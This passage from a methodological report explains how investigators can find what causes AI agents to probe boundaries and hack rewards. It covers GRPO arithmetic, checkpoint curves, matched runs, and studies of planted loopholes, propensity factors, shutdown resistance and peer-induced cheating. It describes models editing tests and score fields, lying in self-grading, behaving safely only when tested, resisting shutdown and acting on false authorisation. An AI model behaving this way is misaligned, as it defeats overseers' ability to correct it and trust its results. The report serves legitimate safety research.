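All of the positive signal on the broken task reinforces the probe, compared with a fifth on the working task, where the rest reinforces honest work. A rollout that correctly reported the dead links and stopped would be among the seven failures, so training would make that report slightly less likely.

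Lowering the reward for the broken task doesn't help, because dividing by *σ* removes the scale of the reward. A reward of 0.1 gives the same advantages as a reward of 1.

GRPO also assigns one advantage to the whole rollout. If an agent fails to get into six services before it gets into a seventh, training reinforces all seven attempts. This may be how rewarding one successful probe teaches a general habit of probing. An agent that probes needlessly and then solves the task honestly also gets full credit for the probing.

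A larger group of rollouts is more likely to contain a rare successful probe. If the model probes successfully in 1% of rollouts, a group of eight contains at least one success about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva ran 325 training runs on programming problems with planted loopholes, using 16 to 64 rollouts per problem. They found that larger groups could make reward hacking take over earlier, and they give the same explanation.

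*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that hosts this kind of training, reports an experiment that comes close to testing the lesson about broken tasks. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to write short texts under rules such as "no commas" and "exactly five sentences". They added a bonus for the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. They kept the prompts and the bonus the same and changed only how the rules counted towards the reward. When a text had to satisfy every rule, which the model almost never managed, it took 38 steps for half of the texts to contain "silver". It took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, which the model satisfied from the start, and 77 steps when the model earned an average over seven rules and could improve gradually.

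Whether a task is out of the model's reach or trivially easy, the part of the reward earned honestly barely varies within a group, so the bonus accounts for nearly all the differences in reward between rollouts. The experiment isolates the learning mechanism, although using a word is not itself boundary-testing.

### Reading the training record

With the training logs, an investigator can do this arithmetic for the actual run. They label the rollouts that contain boundary-testing, calculate each one's advantage within its group, and take the average. If the average is clearly positive, training directly reinforced the behaviour. A positive reward alone doesn't show this, because a probing rollout that scores 1 in a group where every rollout scores 1 has an advantage of zero. The average also misses indirect effects, since learning on one task can change what the model does on another.

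The labels have to come from somewhere other than the grader. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no one can tell from the prompts, responses and grader's verdicts alone whether the grader is accepting wrong answers. They compare two cases with the same grader and the same starting model. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are hacks. The model receives identical rewards in both, so the training records look the same, even to someone who can also see the weights and gradients. A rising reward curve could therefore reflect honest improvement or growing exploitation. A reviewer can do better by comparing the logged actions with a list of what the task permitted, because that list contains information the grader never had.

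Investigators can also trace the behaviour through training. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, and can run each one on the same tasks under the same conditions. This gives a curve of the boundary-testing rate, like the one in which OpenAI saw probing increase. If the rate is already high at the first checkpoint and stays level, the run didn't create the behaviour. If the rate starts rising before an environment enters the training mixture, that environment can't have started the rise.

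A rising curve doesn't establish that training reinforced the behaviour. The model also becomes more capable during training, so it may begin to succeed at probes it had been attempting all along. Counting attempts as well as successes helps with this. The mixture of training tasks also often changes during a run, and using the same test tasks throughout addresses that problem.

Checkpoints also have to be close together. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the share of texts containing the hidden word rose from almost none to about half in roughly 20 steps. Differences in hidden reward within a group peaked around then, when between 34% and 58% of texts contained the word. This follows from the advantage formula, since a group provides the most information about a behaviour when about half its rollouts show it.

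One curve is also only one of those the same training recipe could have produced. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the rollouts hack. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times, changing only the random seed. When they used five runs of a recipe to estimate the median onset of the other five, the estimate was off by 23.5% on average.

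### Matched runs with the flaw repaired

To show that a flaw caused the behaviour, the investigator needs two training runs that start from the same weights and differ only in whether the flaw is present. Even the order of the tasks should be the same. Deng and colleagues used their training simulator to choose four orderings of the same problems, then tested them in real runs. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than under four more ordinary orderings, although the loophole was present throughout. An accidental change in task order could therefore easily be mistaken for the effect of fixing the flaw.

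Among the ordinary orderings, the one that put easy problems first led to hacking comparatively early. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves many hard problems until late in training, when honest successes are too rare to compete with hacks. The advantages in the worked example show the same competition within a single group.

Repairing an impossible task means that forbidden routes no longer get all the reward and that honest rollouts start to get some. A third run can separate these two effects by leaving the links dead but scoring successful probes as zero. All eight rollouts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the task. If the model probes more after the original run than after this one, the reward for probing was responsible. If it probes even less after training on working links, practice at honest work helped too. The investigator should test all three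 models on the same new tasks, including some with dead links, because a model has little occasion to look for a way around links that work.

A comparison is harder to interpret when the control uses different tasks instead of the same tasks with the loophole fixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains models on hackable programming tasks for 50 steps, with 40 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. As a control, it trains models for 50 steps on ordinary bug-fixing tasks whose tests are restored before grading, so editing the tests earns nothing. This control can show what programming practice does without a deliberate loophole. But the two sets of tasks also differ in content, so a difference between the resulting models can't be attributed to the loophole alone.

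Few developers will repeat a full training run several times to answer a question like this. It takes less compute to restart from a checkpoint saved before the rise and train only until the rise should have happened. The checkpoint has to be early enough, because if the model already probes often, the experiment can show whether a flaw sustains the habit but not whether the flaw created it.

Smaller models may also help. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict when a model with 4 billion would start hacking. The median prediction was off by 11.3%, which was more accurate than the estimate from five real runs of the larger model. Both models worked on the same pool of programming problems, so this doesn't establish that a small model can be used to predict the behaviour of an agent with a browser and a network connection.

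### Removing an environment and comparing siblings

An investigator who suspects an environment but can't say what is wrong with it can remove the whole environment from the mixture and train again. If the boundary-testing rate falls, the environment contributed to it, at least in combination with the others. If the rate stays the same, the environment may still teach the behaviour, because two environments with similar flaws can each be enough to teach it. The investigator would then have to remove both to see an effect.

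Removing the environment also shortens training unless something replaces it, and any replacement has its own effects. The best replacement is a repaired copy of the same environment, if one exists.

The environment with the most episodes isn't necessarily the one to remove first. In one of Deng and colleagues' setups, the model could see a few example tests and earn full reward by passing only those. Most of the early programs that exploited this were incorrect solutions that happened to pass. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training. The simulator estimates how strongly a rewarded hack on one problem increases hacking on the others, and it ranked a problem about colouring a grid as the most influential. One example solution to that problem returned 580986 for a five-by-five grid, the right answers for two tiny grids, and zero for everything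 else. These estimates can help identify what to remove, but confirming a problem's influence would require retraining without it.

Comparing sibling models, like the DeepSeek pair in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, requires no new training, but it is the weakest of these methods because siblings usually differ in more than the suspected cause. The supposedly untouched sibling may also have already learned to exploit graders. *From Rebound to Remedy*, a 2026 study of reward hacking during training, avoids this problem by using two small models from late 2024, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B. The paper explains that major developers began adding reinforcement learning with automatic graders to their standard training soon afterwards. With a later model, the researchers couldn't have told whether a hack came from their own training or from the developer's.

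### Training on planted and known flaws

The four games that IBM Research described come from *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. Each game contains one planted loophole:

| Game | What the model does | Exploit it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Context-conditional compliance | Answers harmful and harmless requests written in different styles | Behaves safely only when the style resembles a test |
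| Audited self-grading | Answers questions and reports whether it was right | Claims to be right regardless, when audits are rare |
| Proxy metric gaming | Writes summaries scored on word overlap | Copies text to raise the overlap |
| Reward tampering | Submits code in a file that also contains a score field | Edits the score |

The researchers trained base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models, and tracked their performance on the intended task and how often they cheated. According to IBM Research, models in the compliance and self-grading games found the exploit by chance, received a reward, and then used it more and more. The worked example follows the same sequence. In the summary game, models didn't need to find the exploit by chance because the metric favoured it from the start.

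Ordinary performance measures sometimes stayed level or improved while exploitation increased, so a developer who watched only those measures would have missed the increase. In several cases, an exploit that a model learned through reinforcement learning was more persistent than the same exploit learned by imitating another model.

The researchers knew where each loophole was, so they could connect it to a particular exploit. However, only the reward-tampering game clearly involves boundary-testing, because in the other three the model can cheat without leaving the space it was given.

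In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao used environments whose flaws were already well known. They converted the safety gridworlds to text and used GRPO, with groups of four rollouts, to train Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but not the goal or how the agent earned reward. Before training, every model scored near the floor and showed no gap between observed and hidden reward, so the gap that appeared later was a result of the training.

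In one grid, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, although the designers want it to always avoid the shortcut. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. The larger model was better at the task, but the gap between observed and hidden reward was about 15 points at both sizes.

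In another grid, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. The trained models stepped back and forth over a single tile. The two larger models earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero, while full laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50.

The much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps in this grid without training there, and its observed reward was only about 24. The observed reward is therefore almost the same for laps and the back-and-forth loop, so a model can settle on whichever it finds first. Çağatan and Zhao similarly say that their models never tried the route the designers wanted because they could read the grid well enough to find a nearby reward at once.

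Two other grids had a reward that matched the designers' aim. In one, training worked at every model size. In the other, the smaller models learned to walk into water, because this ended the episode early and avoided the penalty for each further step. A correct reward can still lead to bad behaviour if the model doesn't find the good strategy, so an investigator should not assume that every failure in training comes from a flawed grader.

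### How starting tendencies steer the result

A flawed grader doesn't affect every model in the same way. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that involved combining a set of numbers to reach a target. The puzzle came as two files, one with the problem and one with the test. A model could solve the puzzle, change the target, or rewrite the test so that it always passed. The reward depended on the test, while a separate check that the model never saw recorded whether the answer was right. After training with the same flawed reward, only two of eight models had learned to cheat, and the others got better at arithmetic.

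Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had stayed honest and, before starting reinforcement learning, showed them about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After seeing these solutions, several of the models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3% of final attempts when it always chose its most likely output, but Llama 3.1 8B remained almost completely honest.

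A follow-up experiment came closer to matched runs by fixing the number of worked solutions at 2,000 and replacing honest ones with cheating ones until 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating. Across three small models, cheating was consistently slowest to appear in the 5% condition.

The examples may also affect which exploit a model learns. The 7-billion-parameter model, which had seen cheating solutions, rewrote the test in nearly every case. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat without seeing any always changed the target. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples, but the two models also differ in size, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

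Prime Intellect measured the effect of starting frequency more directly. The researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B for stories about an ancient forest and, in separate runs, rewarded a different hidden word:

| Hidden word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
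| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. The three lowest frequencies would fit one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so their order isn't reliable. But the table shows that training can amplify a behaviour that a small test before training would probably miss.

Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher starting rate of hacking can still take longer to reach onset. This is compatible with Prime Intellect's result, because Prime Intellect changed only the word, while different models and training recipes vary in many other ways that can outweigh the starting rate.

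A toy model from the research group Geodesic helps explain why the starting point matters. It calculates the reinforcement a strategy receives by multiplying the strategy's probability by its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. In one example, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and a hack always succeeds, and the language model starts by working honestly in 10% of attempts, hacking in 1% and failing in the rest. The average reward is 0.09. The reinforcement is 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.09), or 0.071, for honest work and 0.01 × (1 − 0.09), or 0.009, for the hack. Honest work therefore gets almost eight times as much reinforcement, even though the hack earns a higher average reward.

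Honest work loses this lead once the model has almost stopped failing outright. The average reward then approaches 0.80, which leaves honest work with no advantage and the hack with an advantage of 0.20. With enough further training, the toy model always arrives at the hack. In the versions with random sampling, runs from the same starting point can end with different strategies, depending on what the model happened to try in the first few steps. Geodesic stresses that this doesn't prove what happens in language models, but it does match the variation between repeated runs that Deng and colleagues observed.

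### Specific flaws or optimisation in general

Çağatan and Zhao blame optimisation in general for reward hacking, partly because none of the remedies they tried worked:

- giving credit for individual steps instead of whole rollouts
- encouraging the model to explore, which only delayed the exploit
- showing it ten past moves instead of two
- rewarding it for more varied output, which had no effect at a low setting and produced incoherent text at a high one.

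On this view, an investigator who repairs one flaw should expect the model to find another. The alternative is that the model learned the behaviour from identifiable flaws in particular tasks and would not have developed it without them.

The gridworld experiments don't show which of these views is right, because Çağatan and Zhao changed the training method and the size of the model but didn't correct the reward. Their results are good evidence that the remedies they tried don't compensate for a flawed reward, but don't show whether the same models would have behaved well with a reward for completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao also used groups of four rollouts throughout, so they didn't test whether larger groups would have found the better route.

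Theory doesn't support the strongest version of their claim. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a grader can be wrong about every response and still do no harm, for example if it adds the same amount to every true score and so ranks the responses correctly. The harm depends on whether the grader's errors favour behaviour that the model can reach.

Moya and colleagues derive an exact condition for a grader that accepts every correct response but also some hacks. In a simplified model of training, the share of hacks among accepted responses grows if and only if

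(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q*‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² > 0.

G stands for correct responses, H for hacks and N for rejected responses. Each *s* is the direction of weight change that makes that kind of response more likely, and *q* is the current share of hacks among accepted responses (unlike in the GRPO formula, where it is the reward). The first term is positive if learning to give correct responses also makes hacks more likely, and negative if it makes them less likely. The second term is never negative and, with the directions fixed, grows with *q*.

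In the simplest case, a model has one adjustable number for each kind of response, and the expression becomes 2*q* − 1. Hacks then become more common only if they already make up more than half of the accepted responses. An impossible task has no correct responses, so every response the grader accepts is a hack. Real language models share what they learn across tasks, and their threshold could be anywhere. But the condition shows that the same imperfect grader can increase hacking in one model and reduce it in another.

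The puzzle experiment by Khalifa and colleagues also counts against the idea that hacking always follows, since six of their eight models had an easy exploit available and didn't learn it. But these runs may have been too short for hacking to emerge. In Geodesic's toy model, honest work is only a stage before hacking. Training the six models for much longer would test this.

Researchers could vary the proportion of flawed tasks in a training mixture while keeping its total size fixed, as Khalifa and colleagues did with cheating examples. This would help settle whether boundary-testing is caused by specific flaws or by optimisation in general. If specific flaws cause it, it should increase with the proportion of flawed tasks and stay near its starting rate when there are none. If optimisation in general causes it, it should increase with the length of training even after the flawed tasks are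 repaired, probably because the model finds other ways to test boundaries.

Nobody can certify a complex environment as free of flaws, so if boundary-testing still increases after the repairs, one side can blame an undiscovered flaw and the other can say that there will always be one. The second experiment therefore measures how concentrated the effect is, by removing the most influential tasks first and retraining after each removal. If a small fraction of tasks accounts for most of the increase, repairing those tasks is worthwhile even if no grader is ever perfect. If thousands of tasks each contribute a little, the general view is right for practical purposes. Deng and colleagues mention reports that loopholes have begun to appear faster than developers can filter or fix them, which suggests that the second possibility is serious for the largest training runs.

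## Changing one feature of the evaluation at a time

Most investigators can't retrain a model or read its training logs, but they can run the finished model repeatedly and change the evaluation between runs. The weights stay fixed, so if the rate of boundary-testing changes by more than expected by chance, the change in the evaluation caused it.

An investigator can infer little about cause from a single rate in one scenario, because several causes can produce the same rate. Suppose a model searches outside its working folder in 30% of runs. If it is looking for a missing file, supplying the file should end most of the searches. If the cause is vague instructions, a plain prohibition should have the same effect. If neither change has much effect, the investigator has to look for another cause, possibly a habit from training.

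Rates can also differ greatly between scenarios that look alike. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), a study from AISI, tested models in three versions of a scenario about a company's email assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the action the researchers were watching for in 89% of runs of one version, and in one of 2,944 runs of the other two combined. Someone who had seen only one version could have judged the model either reckless or almost perfectly behaved, depending on the version.

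Järviniemi and colleagues argue for studying changes in the rate of a behaviour because different explanations predict different changes. If a model interferes with its own shutdown, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have happened to find a prompt that could have made it do almost anything. Varying whether the model is under threat helps to separate these explanations. If another model interferes less, it may care less about preserving itself, or it may be more reluctant to tamper with any process that people have set up. In this case, it helps to vary whether interfering could affect the outcome at all.

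### Twelve factors in eleven environments

*Propensity Inference*, published in April 2026, applies this approach to 23 models. The researchers registered their questions and analysis in advance. They measured "unsanctioned" behaviour, a broader category than boundary-testing that covers anything a model does on its own initiative against norms or people's intentions. In one environment, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters spam and can misclassify a security alert. In a third, it reviews transcripts of its own copies and can recommend deployment even though the transcripts contain reward hacking. A language model judged each run against a written description of the relevant behaviour.

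The researchers varied twelve factors:

| Group | Factor | What changes between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Goal instruction | Whether the prompt gives the model a goal |
| Strategic | Goal conflict | Whether people's goals conflict with the model's |
| Strategic | Threat | Whether the model faces replacement, a milder threat or none |
| Strategic | Oversight | Whether a person will review its actions |
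| Strategic | Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its aim |
| Strategic | Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning |
| Non-strategic | Conduct instruction | Whether the prompt encourages creativity or warns against misaligned acts |
| Non-strategic | Independence instruction | Whether the model should act alone or consult people |
| Non-strategic | Reasoning instruction | How the model should think about the task |
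| Non-strategic | Filler | How much irrelevant material the environment contains |
| Non-strategic | Date | When the scenario takes place |
| Non-strategic | Reasoning tag | The label the model puts around its written reasoning |

The strategic factors come from instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with very different goals will find some of the same means useful, such as staying switched on. An agent that reasoned this way should behave differently when it faces a threat or when nobody is watching, but the theory gives no reason to expect the date to affect its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues call the division a judgement, and it is loose, since an instruction to act independently could also matter to a strategic agent.

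For each run, the software chose a value for every factor at random and independently of the others. This lets researchers change many features at once and still separate their effects. Runs with a threat and runs without one have, on average, the same mix of other features, so a difference between them is an effect of the threat. The researchers collected 628,653 runs, but the eleven environments come from only six scenarios, and a few factors are missing from some of them, so the evidence is less varied than one might expect from so many runs.

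The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁(F₁) − … − *c*₁₂(F₁₂))).

F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the twelve factors in a run. The number *b* sets the starting rate for a particular model in a particular environment, and each *c* is the amount a factor's value adds or subtracts. The Bayesian analysis began with a vague assumption about each number and used the data to narrow that number to a range.

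### Reading an odds ratio

The regression gives effects as odds ratios. The odds of a behaviour are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds when a feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In the formula, raising a factor's *c* by some amount multiplies the odds by the exponential of that amount.

An odds ratio of 2 adds about two percentage points to a starting rate of 2%, but about 17 to a starting rate of 50%. At 2%, the odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Doubling them gives 0.0408, which converts back to a rate of 0.0408/1.0408, or about 3.9%. At 50%, the odds are 1, and doubling them gives 2, which converts back to a rate of 2/3, or about 67%.

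Odds ratios allow a fairer comparison between models or environments with different starting rates. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2. The first change is a strong clue to a cause, while the second could be a minor influence. The ordinary rate is the right figure for estimating how many incidents to expect, because a one-in-a-million behaviour is still very rare after an increase with an odds ratio of 5.

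This regression assumes that the factors' effects on the odds multiply. Two factors with odds ratios of 2 would together multiply the odds by 4, raising a rate of 2% to about 7.5%. The assumption fails if one factor matters only when another is present. Järviniemi and colleagues checked the formula's fit for a few combinations of model and environment. Even with extra factors specific to each environment, it captured on average about half of the variation that the settings could have predicted. The twelve main factors alone often captured much less.

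### What changed the rate

Four factors had the largest effects: whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with people's goals, whether the prompt discouraged actions that people wouldn't approve of, and whether it told the model to act independently. When the goal factors had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular environment, they raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Threats to the model and claims about whether anyone could read its reasoning had less consistent effects.

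To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers fitted the regression four times, with the strategic factors only, the non-strategic factors only, all twelve, and none. They measured how much each group improved the predictions, both on its own and when added to the other group, and averaged the two improvements. The groups predicted about equally well, with strategic factors accounting for slightly over half of the total improvement. For most models, the strategic share was between 30% and 70%. The comparison covers 17 models because the other six misbehaved too rarely to give a clear answer. The researchers found no trend in the share as models became more capable.

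A different choice of twelve factors, or a blunter way of presenting the same ones, would have changed each group's share, so the even split doesn't show that models are half strategic. The individual effects are more useful to someone investigating a particular model. For example, whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't choosing it mainly for its consequences. But the researchers often conveyed this subtly, so models may have missed it. In one scenario, the model could have worked out from the user's calendar that withholding an email would achieve nothing, because the user was due to meet the recipient later that day.

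A large effect can still leave the motive unclear. More capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict, and the effect was especially large in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. Much of the effect came from an environment in which a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification instead when their goal conflicted with the company's. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may have been ordinary caution in a tense situation. The experiment shows that the conflict triggered the behaviour, but a model stalling to advance its own goal could have produced the same results.

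The study varies the evaluations but not the training, so it can show that an instruction to act independently brings out a behaviour in a finished model, but not whether training on flawed tasks made the model susceptible to that instruction. To find that out, researchers would have to make the same evaluation changes for two models whose training differed only in whether it included flawed tasks.

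### Circular analysis

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments. They had to modify the environments until some appeared, sometimes trying around a dozen changes. Researchers often do this, and it creates a problem called circular analysis. If someone has tuned a scenario until a behaviour appears, almost any later change will seem to reduce that behaviour.

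Chance alone can produce this effect. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model. The true rate of misbehaviour is 2% in all of them, and the researcher runs each version 50 times. There is about an 80% chance that at least one version shows misbehaviour in three or more runs, an apparent rate of at least 6%. The researcher keeps that version, removes the threat, runs it again and sees a rate of around 2%. The threat appears to have tripled the rate of misbehaviour, although it had no effect.

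Repeating the unchanged version would expose this mistake, because its rate would also fall back to 2%. A subtler problem would survive repetition: the tuning may have produced a combination of details that really does provoke the model. Removing the threat disturbs this combination, but changing a name or a deadline might do so too. One remedy is to compare the removal with an irrelevant change of similar size. If moving the scenario to another month lowers the rate as much as removing the threat does, the drop doesn't show that the threat matters more than other details.

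Järviniemi and colleagues tested modifications on randomly drawn models and combinations of the factors, and tried to raise the average rate, to avoid tuning the environments to one model or combination. The draws still favoured some values. Goal conflict was present in 75% of runs and a threat of replacement in 50%, which gave these settings more influence over the tuning. The researchers expect this to bias the estimates somewhat, but not enough to change their main findings.

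These precautions protect comparisons between factors, but the environments still aren't typical of ordinary use, because the researchers selected them for producing misbehaviour. The Claude 4.5 models also often remarked, unprompted, that they seemed to be in a test, so their behaviour may differ in real work.

The same problem arises when an investigator starts from a real incident, because an incident attracts attention only when the behaviour has occurred. If the investigator fixes a broken link, reruns the task ten times and sees no probing, the link may have been the cause, or the probing may have been rare all along. The investigator should first run the original environment many times to measure how often probing occurs, and only then fix the link.

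### Anecdotes and missing controls

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, had already criticised research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't share, for relying on striking examples. They also work at AISI, and their criticism influenced the design of *Propensity Inference*. They compare scheming research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers took it as a new compound word, but they hadn't counted how often she produced meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

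Model evaluations can go wrong in the same two ways. A researcher who reads thousands of transcripts and publishes the most alarming one hasn't shown how often the behaviour occurs. A researcher who writes a scenario in which blackmail is the only way to reach a goal may have prompted the blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues also object to treating perfect behaviour as the baseline, because models make mistakes and their output is partly random. One of their examples is a study in which models played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They accept that this is hacking, but the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones.

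They propose adding a control condition, a version of the scenario that differs only in the supposed cause. For studies where a model has conflicting instructions about its own shutdown, they suggest a harmless parallel in which the researcher tells the model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as much as it wavers over shutdown, the conflict explains the behaviour, and shutdown does not.

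One alarming transcript is a good reason to investigate boundary-testing, but it can't identify the cause, even when the possible harm is severe. Summerfield and colleagues accept that single examples can reveal worst cases. They also point out that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and only the pattern over many calls can settle which. An investigator therefore needs both individual examples and the pattern across many of them.

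### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025, Palisade Research and Google DeepMind changed the instructions in versions of the same scenario and disagreed about what the results meant. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Palisade's setup. A model solved a list of maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

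Palisade then added instructions to the user's message. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task, and in 2% when told that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter prompting. The position of the instruction probably explains the discrepancy, because Palisade also tested it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message.

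Google DeepMind's researchers built their own version for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the command that would trigger the shutdown. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with the original instructions, in 84% when told in advance that it might see a shutdown message and must comply, and in all of them when a message gave shutdown priority over everything else. These figures aren't comparable with Palisade's, because DeepMind's stricter measure would count a model as non-compliant if it saved its answers or looked at a file before shutting down.

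The fully successful message also told Gemini to keep fetching problems. The researchers added this instruction because Gemini had sometimes issued no command at all, apparently believing that stopping was the way to accept shutdown. Some of the earlier "resistance" was a misunderstanding about how to obey, so the last improvement can't be credited to the priority rule alone.

Two other changes bear more directly on the cause. First, the researchers kept the clarified instructions but told the models that the shutdown would lead to their being wiped and replaced, which should have increased resistance if the models wanted to survive. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini still complied every time. Then the researchers restored the original instructions but requested the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models again complied in every run. Because this change removed the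 conflict between shutting down and finishing the task without adding an order against resisting, the result suggests that the models had resisted in order to finish the task.

Palisade largely accepts that explanation. One of its researchers has said that the group never attributed the behaviour to a general will to survive, and that something like a drive to complete tasks accounts for much of it. But Live Science quotes Palisade's view that ambiguity and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation", and the priority instruction didn't eliminate resistance in every model it tested. The researcher also said that the group found the behaviour in roughly the second setup it tried. If so, circular analysis is a less likely explanation, but outsiders can't check the researcher's account.

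Both groups can be right about their own experiments. The original instructions left the priority unclear, and clarifying it greatly reduced resistance in most models. The lack of clarity may not have been the only cause, since a firm instruction can also outweigh an inclination without removing it. Ambiguity also doesn't explain the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4, which received the same instruction. Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from Palisade's result, because the scenario involved no serious harm and only one type of task, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He counts Google DeepMind's finding as a further reason for caution.

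### Claimed authority and peer behaviour on impossible tasks

Zhang's *The Troy Moment* (September 2026) kept a set of impossible tasks the same and varied what the agent was told about them. The study used seven of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from ImpossibleBench and did not allow the agent to edit the tests. Zhang ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash under four conditions. In the default condition, the agent was given a note explaining the contradiction and stating that editing the test would be out of scope. A second version of the note added that another agent had edited the test without penalty. A third added instead that another agent's edit had been blocked and reversed as a violation. A fourth included a false claim that a person in charge had authorised the edit.

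The false authorisation led to three forbidden edits, while reports of another agent's conduct led to none. Sol made two of the edits in seven runs with a full set of tools, including a command line and a text editor. It made none in seven runs with more limited tools, which required it to write out each change as a patch. Sol seriously considered the edit in five of the runs with full tools and one of the runs with limited tools. Gemini made the third edit, in one of five runs with a different prompt, and undid it on the next turn. A check of the final files would have missed this edit, but Zhang's software had logged every write.

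The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Zhang had between two and seven usable runs for each combination of model, condition and setup. Seven runs with no edits are compatible with a true rate of up to 35%, and chance could easily produce a difference between two in seven and none in seven. The fuller tools gave Sol new abilities as well as an easier way to edit, so even a larger sample couldn't have isolated the effect of convenience. If the pattern is real, though, a simple regression would miss it, because the tools mattered mainly when the agent had also received a false permission.

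The stricter of Zhang's two prompts told agents never to treat a peer's behaviour as authorisation, which may explain why peers had no effect under it. But reports about peers also produced no edits under the other prompt, which was adapted from ImpossibleBench and lacked this rule. Changing the prompt did affect how runs ended. In the default condition, Fable referred the problem to a human in all seven runs with the strict prompt and the fuller tools, but in none of the seven runs with the adapted prompt, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. An evaluator who counted referrals to humans as a sign of good character would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same model depending on the prompt.

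### A teammate's accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a much larger study, reports a strong effect of peers. In its 17 preregistered experiments, agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests and writing code for specific test inputs. They also let the agent write "ABORT" and explain why, so the cheating can't be explained by the lack of an exit option, which had a large effect in ImpossibleBench. Most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

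In teams, each agent could open a record of the code that its teammates had submitted. One sentence in the team instructions stated that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round the record was still empty, yet 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to the sentence about acceptance and then took the record apart, one element at a time:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
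|---|---|
| Empty team record, no acceptance sentence | 4 of 68 |
| Acceptance sentence only, working alone | 30 of 68 |
| Teammate's cheat, neither label nor sentence | 54 of 84 |
| Teammate's cheat with the sentence, no label | 74 of 84 |
| Teammate's cheat with the label, no sentence | 68 of 84 |
| Teammate's cheat with both | 81 of 84 |

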